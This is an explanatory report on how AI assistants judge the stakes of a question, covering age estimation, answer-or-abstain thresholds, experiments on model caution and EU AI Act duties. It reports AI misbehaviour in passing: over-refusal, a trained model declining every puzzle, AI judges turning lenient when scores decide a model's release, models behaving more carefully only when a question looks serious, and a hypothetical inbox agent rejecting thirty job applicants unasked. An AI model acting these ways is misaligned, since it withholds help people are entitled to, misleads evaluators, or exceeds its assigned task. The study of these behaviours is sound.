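The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. That fits the results, but a missing alert doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to detect the danger, since OpenAI may require stronger evidence to notify a parent than to change an answer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether ChatGPT missed the danger or detected it without triggering an alert. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops industry guidance, notes that chatbots detect and evaluate mental health risks in different and often opaque ways.

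Giving the system more context also increases surveillance. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as a user's vulnerability, could make manipulation easier. An office assistant that labels an employee's chats as high-stakes creates a record that her employer might want to see, even if the assistant never stores what she typed.

### Estimating whether a user is a child

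A child's age can turn an ordinary question into a high-stakes one, and children often leave out their age or give a false one. OpenAI therefore estimates age from account signals. When the rollout began in January 2026, these included how long the account had existed, when it was usually active, how its use changed over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the service normally for months may start being treated as a teenager.

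OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, the company has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. This version reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play, but the account stays active. When the system isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version.

Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. According to heise online's *Youth protection*, it looks for what it calls "subtle signs" that a user is a minor. Gizmodo reports that in December 2025 the company announced it would deactivate the accounts of users it suspected were under 18. On phones, Claude can also use the age held by Apple's or Google's app store, because new laws in some US states require the stores to share it. This check can stop someone from creating an account or signing in,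 according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

### How often age estimates are wrong

The only specific error rate made public comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time (cited in Keegan, *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*). The Decoder, citing the same report, puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. At that error rate, around 12 million of them would be treated as adults. The system may have improved since then, but OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rate.

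The 12% is also hard to interpret without the rate of the opposite error, because a system can miss fewer children by classifying more adults as children. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so about 900 million are adults if the estimate of 100 million minors is right. Misclassifying 1% of those adults would put about 9 million of them in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from misclassified adults but doesn't say how common the problem is.

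The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that the system can miss even obvious evidence of a user's age. The testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The tests don't give an error rate for real teenagers, because adult testers may not behave like children in other ways, such as when they log in.

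### Appeals and the cost of each mistake

Adults can correct a mistake by proving their age. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. Once a user is confirmed as an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic can also ask existing users to verify their age if there are signs that they may be under 18, and the evidence can include a government ID or photos of their face. Users have to correct errors in the app store's records with Apple or Google.

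These checks don't work equally well for everyone. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes a Claude account that Anthropic had paused because it suspected the user was a child. The face check failed repeatedly, and the user expected to lose the account and all its chats when the verification link expired after 28 days. This is one person's experience, but it shows how much a false positive can harm a user when the penalty is losing access.

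The right cut-off depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are relative to each other. If treating a child as an adult is m times as bad as treating an adult as a child, the system should apply the child's rules once the probability that the user is a child exceeds 1 / (1 + m). The cut-off is 10% if missing a child is nine times as bad, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Giving an adult OpenAI's teen version by mistake does relatively little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify using it. Suspending an adult's account by mistake does much more harm, so a suspension needs stronger evidence or an appeal process that reliably works.

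Age prediction also doesn't identify the person a question is about. Adult employees would ask almost all of the questions the office assistant receives about children's health. The system could correctly identify them all as adults and still fail to detect that a patient is two years old.

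## How should a model behave when it infers that the stakes are high?

When the stakes look high, a model should need more confidence before it answers, unless leaving the person without an answer would also be dangerous. It can often reach that confidence by asking a question or making a narrower claim, so it should rarely have to refuse. Current models don't do this reliably. In most experiments, their behavior changes little or not at all when researchers state the consequences of an error, and signs of high stakes in the question itself have mixed effects.

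### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering has a positive expected value only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The model should therefore answer above that threshold and stay silent below it. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%.

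The model often can't determine which case applies. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant about ibuprofen without mentioning her other medicines, and there is a 20% chance that a wrong answer would lose 99 points and an 80% chance that it would lose 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.6, which puts the bar at 20.6 / 21.6, or about 95%. Even a fairly small chance of serious harm moves the bar most of the way to 99%.

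Silence can do harm too. If it costs w points, the model should answer when p − (1 − p) × c is greater than −w, and the bar becomes:

(c − w) / (1 + c)

With c = 99 and w = 50, the bar falls to 49%. Someone with chest pain who asks whether to call an ambulance may wait too long if the assistant doesn't answer. The stakes are also high for the employee with the blood thinner, but she loses much less by waiting to ask a pharmacist, so only her conversation gives the model a good reason to hold back.

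| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Cost of silence (w) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% chance that an error is costly | 20.6 | 0 | About 95% |
| Costly error, harmless silence | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| Costly error, harmful silence | 99 | 50 | 49% |

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a test of 15,000 questions whose errors carry different penalties. They set the penalty for an unnecessary refusal at 2 points. Their ranking of 20 models changed little when they varied this penalty between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upwards. Which model is best therefore depends partly on how bad the evaluator considers an unnecessary refusal to be.

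### Chow's rule and confidence targets

The rule is much older than language models. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two early papers by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error, d for a rejection and zero for a right answer. A machine should accept its best guess only when the probability that the guess is right exceeds 1 − d. The formula with c and w is the same rule in different units, with d = (1 + w) / (1 + c).

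Chow's rule depends on good probability estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. But the model does not need an exact figure. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

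Small errors in a model's confidence matter much more when the confidence required to answer is very high. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in its medical answers but is right only 95% of the time. At c = 99, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 99, the model appears to meet the required 99% confidence but loses an average of 4 points per answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, applies the same idea to language models. It argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. It proposes that each test question state a confidence target, t, and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for errors, so targets of 50%, 75% and 90% carry penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and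 colleagues, 2026), calls questions with stated scoring "open rubric" questions.

A model given a stated target doesn't have to infer the stakes. Kalai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The office assistant has to infer the stakes, since the employee won't tell it how many points it would lose for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a threshold, and suggest that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be.

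### How the rule can conflict with a safety limit

When 5% of its answers are about health, the office assistant gives 50,000 health answers a day, of which 500 are seriously wrong. If each right answer gains one point and each seriously wrong one loses 99, the gains and losses cancel out, and the assistant would score the same by refusing every health question. To do better, it has to identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

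Suppose the model's 5,000 least certain answers contain 410 of the 500 errors. If it withholds those 5,000 answers, it gives 45,000 answers with 90 errors, which is within the safety limit of 100 errors a day. The answers it gives are worth 44,910 − 90 × 99 = 36,000 points, but employees never see the 4,590 correct answers it withholds.

Withholding uncertain answers could do more harm than giving them. If each withheld answer lost 50 points, withholding the 5,000 answers would lose 250,000 points, while giving them would lose only 36,000, errors included. The assistant should then give the uncertain answers, even though this would break the safety limit, because the limit counts harmful answers but not the harm people suffer when they get no answer.

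### Responses between answering and refusing

A model has other options besides answering or staying silent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response that still meets the confidence target. One way to do this is to make a less specific claim, which is often easier to get right. The assistant may not know whether two tablets would harm the employee, but it can be almost certain that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding.

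| Response | What it could mean for the ibuprofen question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Ask which blood thinner she takes and whether she has had an ulcer | She may not reply |
| State uncertainty | Explain that the danger depends on her dose and medical history | She may ignore a vague warning |
| Use a stronger model or more reasoning | Pass the question to a model with better medical results | Extra time and cost |
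| Direct her to urgent help | Tell her to get emergency care if she is vomiting blood | Some unnecessary visits |
| Narrow the scope | Explain the bleeding risk and advise her to check with a pharmacist first | Her pain may last longer |
| Refuse | Decline to discuss medicines | She may take the tablets anyway |

In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a high-stakes case, an assistant that is 90% confident does better to stay silent than to answer immediately, because answering has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20.6 = −1.16 and silence is worth 0. But suppose that one question would reveal which case it is. The assistant could then answer in the ordinary case, where answering is worth 0.8, and stay silent in the high-stakes case. The ordinary case has an 80% chance, so asking is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average, minus the loss from the delay, as long as the employee replies accurately.

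*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which Google researchers tested how people react to such questions. The 163 participants asked about their own health. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, only one of ten directly answered the chatbot's questions, which were scattered through long replies. Some participants missed them or thought they were rhetorical. The third study, with 12 people, tested a layout that put the questions and the answer in separate columns.

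In the last study, a blinded comparison, 130 people each used a chatbot trained to ask for context and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The first chatbot asked specific questions in 88% of its opening replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use in future. The chatbots also had different layouts, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the advice was correct or whether anyone's health improved.

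More reasoning can also make a model worse at declining questions it can't answer. When Lei and colleagues turned on high reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 79% to 63%. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern. A stronger model may therefore give the employee a better answer if it has the facts, but be less likely to notice that a crucial fact is missing.

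A separate tool can also warn the user after the model has answered. In the field study of safety nudges by Elangovan and colleagues, users rated 80% of the health and legal warnings helpful, but the warnings had little measurable effect on what users did next. They asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance.

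Warnings may also make people trust unflagged answers too much. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and participants reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often during the week with warnings. Such trust would be risky with a detector that misses more than half of high-stakes conversations.

### What developers have written and built

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues describe this ranking as vague. It doesn't give the size of c or w, so it can't determine how confident a model needs to be. Under the Model Spec, models should also express uncertainty by default when a wrong answer could cause major real-world harm. On medical, legal and financial questions, they should provide useful information and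 briefly state their limits, rather than give the kind of advice that only licensed professionals may give.

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, such as maximising the user's freedom, and encourage the model to point teenagers towards trusted people offline. The model is also meant to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. ChatGPT applies these principles using the company's age estimates, so a child mistaken for an adult may not benefit from them.

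OpenAI has also given ChatGPT a way to switch to a stronger model. In September 2025 it announced that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. An unnecessary switch does the user little harm, because they still get an answer. But the system can't help when it fails to recognise a conversation as sensitive, and the ibuprofen question contains no sign of distress.

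Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on the harm of not helping, and doesn't treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. This is close to the calculation with a 20% chance of a high-stakes case, but without numbers. Even when a business has restricted Claude to other topics, the constitution asks it to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information if a life is at risk. An office assistant built on Claude should therefore do this when a user asks about chest pain, even if it is restricted to spreadsheets.

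OpenAI's system defaults to the teen version when a user's age is uncertain. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adjust to signs that a user is a minor, but not assume so from inconclusive evidence. Part of the difference may come from the companies' products, since OpenAI offers a version for teenagers and Anthropic restricts its own Claude app to adults.

### Do models respond to stated stakes?

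Researchers can test the basic rule by telling a model the penalty for an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *Honesty over Accuracy*, giving 11 frontier models school mathematics, medical exam and graduate-level science questions with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions, whatever the penalty, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

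Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same with a different set of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They then applied the rule themselves, withholding any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On a very difficult exam with high penalties, this improved the average score of all ten models, and GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to just below zero. But withholding every answer would have scored zero, and none of the ten did better than that, which suggests that they were still too confident.

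Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 more than 4,000 obscure factual questions. All four models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by declining every question. It helped to have the model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two versions disagreed.

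The wording of the instructions may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. These models responded to the option to abstain rather than to the stakes, and a model that declines many health questions might be doing the same.

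Models make some use of their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when free to decide, tended to decline once its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be too low a threshold for most medical questions. Moon reports that the same research also found excessive caution in GPT-4o, which declined 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

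Training can produce a stronger response than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles and subtracted points for wrong answers. With penalties of 1 to 5, the model learned to decline 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. When they trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. A provider could therefore train a separate cautious model for health questions, but would still have to decide which conversations to send to that model.

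### Do models respond to implied stakes?

In ordinary conversations, nobody states a penalty, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. Lei and colleagues asked four models to assess the risk of each question before they answered. This raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's overall score from 0.61 to 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1. It made almost no difference for Qwen3.7 Plus, but a simple reminder that it could refuse raised that model's score from 0.66 to 0.77. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so any prompt that encouraged refusal was likely to help.

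*ContextAdapt* (2026) compared matched scenarios with high and low stakes. Models behaved appropriately in 93.7% of the high-stakes versions and 83.4% of the low-stakes ones. In medical scenarios, several models reliably disclosed information when omitting it would have had serious consequences, but did so much less often when the consequences seemed minor. The result reversed when the task was to protect confidentiality, where models behaved appropriately in 81.0% of the high-stakes versions and 95.9% of the low-stakes ones. The models appeared to share more information as the stakes rose, whether or not it was appropriate.

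Models can also become less careful when asked for practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether four models would avoid treating a statistical link as proof of cause and effect. The models avoided this error in 92% to 100% of answers to academic questions, but in only 7% to 18% of answers to requests for practical advice based on the same statistics. People are more likely to act on practical advice, so the models were less careful where an error could do more damage. Prompting the models to correct their own answers restored much of the caution, which suggests that they had the ability but didn't use it.

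Some apparent caution may only be a change of tone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models used significantly more hedging words in 35 of 49 comparisons when users described their feelings. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found a pattern in a model's activations that researchers could strengthen or weaken to make its replies more or less cautious. When they strengthened it, the model answered a question about buying a laptop with advice to consider long-term financial goals. Extra words such as "carefully" don't make an answer more accurate, and they could make an important warning easier to miss.

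### When the inference is wrong

A model will often misjudge the stakes, but the rule can account for this by treating a flag as a change in the probability of high stakes, not as proof of them. Suppose that a wrong answer loses 99 points in a high-stakes conversation and 1 point in any other, and that the office assistant uses the probe described earlier. At a health share of 5%, the bar would be about 99% for flagged conversations and 80% for the rest. The bar for unflagged conversations is well above 50% because the probe misses so many high-stakes ones.

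At a health share of 0.5%, more than four in five flags are false alarms, yet the threshold for a flagged conversation would still be about 95%. The assistant's response to a flag therefore matters. Refusing would turn away almost 10,000 people a day over ordinary questions, while asking one short question would only slow them down.

People also misdescribe themselves, for example by claiming to be a nurse to get a higher dose, or by asking about "a friend" out of embarrassment. A model can treat such claims as evidence rather than proof, and give more weight to those that call for caution. Believing a 13-year-old who falsely claims to be a nurse could lead to an overdose, while believing an adult who falsely claims to be 13 would probably just make the answer gentler than necessary. Real nurses would sometimes get less detail than they need, although a hospital could avoid this by confirming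 in the assistant's instructions who its users are.

A person's dialect could also affect whether a model infers that the stakes are high. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. The study didn't test medical stakes, but a model with such associations might also misread how urgent a message is or how much its writer knows. Providers can check for this by writing the same request in several dialects and comparing how often the model flags it as high-stakes and how it answers. Equal flag rates wouldn't be enough, since one group could still get more refusals while another gets more useful questions.

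### Too much caution

Over-refusal is a serious risk. The model that learned to decline every puzzle would get a perfect score from a provider that counted only harmful answers. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions change with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. For the office assistant, the provider should also count the correct answers it withholds and check what happens to the people who don't get them.

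A related objection is that adults should be free to take risks with their own health, money and legal affairs. A model can meet much of this objection by explaining the danger and leaving the decision to the user. The user may also know better than the model how harmful it would be to get no answer, for example because the nearest clinic is a day's journey away. But explanations can also influence the decision. In the Chinese hospital experiment, a chatbot that attached cautions to some treatments and not others appeared to change what doctors prescribed. The objection is also weaker when a parent asks about a child, because the child bears the risk.

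### Tests that no longer match real use

Safety assessments could be less informative if a model adjusts its behaviour to the apparent stakes. If it is careful only when a question looks serious, a test full of obvious emergencies will show it at its best. It may answer the ibuprofen question less carefully, because that question looks routine until the blood thinner comes up. The results on practical advice show how large such a gap can be, since a test with only academic questions would have shown almost perfect caution.

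The same problem can affect the graders, because many assessments use language models to score answers. *Context Over Content* (2026) told AI judges what would happen as a result of their scores. The judges became more lenient when high scores would release a model to millions of users, although the researchers had expected them to become stricter. A provider can reduce this risk by not telling the judge what depends on the result and by having people check a sample of the scores.

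Assessors can also write several versions of each question, with the same medical facts but more or less obvious signs of danger, and compare the answers. Running the test with and without the detector would show how much the assistant's caution depends on the detector. If the assistant handles the ibuprofen question well only when the detector flags it, the provider can learn little from a good average score about how the assistant handles conversations the detector misses.

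## Who must re-assess the system under European law?

Under the EU's AI Act, whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose must assess it for that purpose. This is normally the provider, but a business that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes a provider and takes on the same duties. Use drift alone doesn't trigger these duties, so the share of the office assistant's use that concerns health could rise from 0.5% to 5% without anyone having to test its health answers. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and companies still disagree with the Commission about how much responsibility the providers of general assistants have.

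### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain the two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a product regulated under existing law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A system can also qualify through its use, under Annex III of the AI Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services.

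Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, when there is no actual use to examine. According to the European Commission, adding a human reviewer doesn't change the purpose, so that alone can't take a system out of the high-risk category.

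A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics, so a tool that ranks job applicants would rarely qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

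Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. They also need a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so the provider often does any re-assessment too.

### When a customer becomes the provider

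Under Article 25(1) of the Act, the provider's duties pass to another business if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), they also pass to a business that changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. This rule is the closest the Act comes to addressing use drift, because it can apply when nobody has altered the software.

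If a hospital adapted the office assistant to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need to know how the model was built and tested. The original provider normally has to supply that information and reasonable technical access. Article 25(2) removes this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital could then have to assess the system without the information and access it needs.

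CERRE points out two further gaps. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to assist the provider, with no exception for suppliers that forbade high-risk use, so the original provider may still have to help. The Act also doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the original one that it has taken over. A company that sells access to its model through an API might never learn that a hospital had become the provider in its place.

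### Substantial modification without a first assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial if the first assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. According to the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts of the system that the change doesn't affect.

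The retailer in CERRE's example would probably be making substantial changes if it started using its applicant-ranking system to choose existing staff for promotion, fed in their attendance and performance records, and added a feature that analyses video. It is less clear whether the changes would be substantial if the retailer only retrained the system on the past year's applications or lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist.

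Who must re-assess the system depends partly on what the provider's first assessment covered, because changes the provider planned for there don't count as substantial. A provider that assesses a system for many kinds of job does more work at the start but leaves its customers less to re-assess later.

The office assistant wasn't high-risk when it went on sale, so there is no first assessment to compare with. According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, changes to an AI system generally have no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk. A gradual shift in the assistant's use therefore has no effect under the Act until its purpose becomes high-risk.

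Comparing a system with its own first assessment can also miss the effects of a change to another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to set the alarm threshold for patients on the ward. The provider of the first system improves its estimates through an update it had planned from the start. Nobody has modified the alarm system, but it now receives risk scores unlike those its provider used to validate it, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

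### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 is the most disputed part of the Commission's draft. It applies when a provider's materials describe a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would then treat the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would therefore be high-risk from the start, regardless of how customers later used it.

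A provider can't rule out a high-risk use with a sentence in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. It has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

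If the office assistant's terms forbade customers to use it for recruitment, but its website showed a manager ranking applicants with it, the exclusion would fail. The exclusion would probably hold if the website, manual and sales presentations showed only emails, meetings and spreadsheets, and all of them ruled out recruitment. If an employee ranked applicants with it anyway, that would be reasonably foreseeable misuse.

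Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include it in the system's intended purpose. This is in tension with the Act's concept of misuse, under which a use can be foreseeable and still fall outside the intended purpose. The two are compatible as long as regulators rely first on the provider's own broad presentation of the system and use foreseeability only as support. If they gave foreseeability more weight, almost any capable assistant would count as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

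### Do the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude high-risk uses?

The three companies' usage policies mostly attach conditions to high-risk uses instead of excluding them. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, education, credit and migration. They also forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review consumer-facing advice and decisions in health care, law, employment and several other fields. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in similar areas, unless a human supervises them.

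Under that wording, none of the policies would take a broadly marketed assistant out of the high-risk category. A customer who has a manager approve each shortlist may comply with all three, but ranking applicants is still a listed high-risk use. The companies could argue that with human review, their models do only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt. But under the draft, adding human review isn't enough to qualify for the exemption, which also doesn't cover profiling.

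The companies change these policies often, but stricter wording alone would not satisfy paragraph 12. According to DLA Piper, many providers of general-purpose systems explicitly promote them for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. These providers would also have to change their marketing.

### Should the provider or the customer carry the duty?

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends. A customer can change that purpose only by becoming a provider under Article 25. DLA Piper argues that the user sets the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, because the user determines what the system is for. This matches how people use these products but not the Act's definition, and DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 complicates the position for companies that sell general assistants.

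The software industry objects that no provider can block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. BSA, a trade group, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. In its view, Article 25 already identifies one accountable party, the business that changed the purpose, and the original provider often can't see or control what that business does.

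In the blog post *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Act's Advisory Forum, takes the opposite view and accuses the industry of misrepresenting the paragraph. On this reading, it applies only to providers that present a system as able to do anything and set no real limits on its use. A provider can either comply with the high-risk rules or sell a version that actually prevents high-risk uses. Abeldantas argues that companies can hardly claim they cannot constrain their models, since they have already trained them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

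Both sides treat paragraph 12 as more of a technical requirement than its wording supports. It calls for providers to describe limits consistently, but doesn't explicitly require the model to refuse. The comparison with bombs is also weaker than it looks. Requests for bomb-making instructions are usually easy to recognise, but a request to summarise a CV could come from an applicant improving her own or a manager deciding whom to reject. Still, BSA's claim that a provider must prevent every high-risk use goes beyond the text, and a company can stop advertising its assistant to recruiters.

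The dispute also affects who must assess the system. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If paragraph 12 makes a general assistant high-risk from the start, a customer who uses it for recruitment doesn't change its category, and most of the duty probably stays with the original provider. If the assistant is not high-risk at first, the customer takes on the duty. Either would need the other's help to assess the system properly, because the provider knows the model better and the customer knows which decisions depend on its answers.

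### A recruiting tool, an HR department and an agent

A CERRE paper applies these rules to four cases built on the same general-purpose assistant. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among CERRE's corporate members, supported or contributed to the paper's series. CERRE states that the views are the author's own, but Microsoft sells such an assistant and would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules.

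The simplest case is the firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of the assistant. CERRE concludes that the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). It has deliberately built a product for a listed use, so it must carry out the assessment even though it did not modify the underlying model.

The case is harder when HR staff use the general assistant that their employer licensed for everyone. Under the Commission's draft, the test is whether a tool materially influences a decision about a person. The draft exempts purely procedural tasks, such as structuring the data in a CV or finding duplicates, but not scoring or ranking candidates. Asking for a plain summary of each CV may therefore be exempt, but asking for a comparison of ten candidates' skills and then relying on it probably is not.

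Even when a use is clearly high-risk, the question remains whether the employer has changed the system's purpose. A manager might have told staff to compare candidates this way, or two employees might have started doing so without telling anyone. CERRE warns that a low threshold for finding a change of purpose could turn many ordinary employers into providers, with all the duties of one. It raises the same concern about university teachers who use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. But under a high threshold, an employer could rely on AI comparisons for years without any assessment, as long as it never officially adopted the practice.

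CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the civil society group CDT Europe has also asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' duties. The group is concerned that people who formally make a decision may rely too heavily on the system's suggestions. That concern applies directly to the HR department, where a human makes every final choice.

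CERRE's last case is an agent that performs a high-risk task nobody assigned to it. For example, a manager might ask the office assistant to clear her inbox, and it might reject thirty job applicants while doing so. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this case because the manager never decided to use the assistant for recruitment. The Commission's draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose, but nobody intended one in this case.

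Paragraph 12 would sometimes fill this gap. If the provider sold the agent as able to handle any office task, recruitment would probably be part of its intended purpose, and the provider would be responsible from the start. If the provider consistently excluded recruitment, it is unclear who would have to assess the agent for that use.

### Medical, legal and child-facing uses

The Act covers only part of the current medical, legal and child-facing use of general assistants. Paragraph 12 can add high-risk uses to a system's purpose, but only uses the Act already covers.

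| Use | Position under the AI Act | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device software that needs an outside assessment | High-risk through product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Everyday health questions to a general assistant | Usually not high-risk | – |
| Helping a judge apply the law | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
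| Advising a tenant about an eviction | Not listed | – |
| Deciding school admissions or grading students | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Companion chat | Transparency duties only | 2 August 2026 |
| Safety component of a toy that needs an outside assessment | High-risk through product law | 2 August 2028 |

Most medical software enters the high-risk category through medical device law. The AI Act doesn't extend that law to new products, as the European Commission explains in its draft. So paragraph 12 probably can't turn the office assistant into a medical device, even if many employees ask it about ibuprofen. That would have to happen under device law, which also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states.

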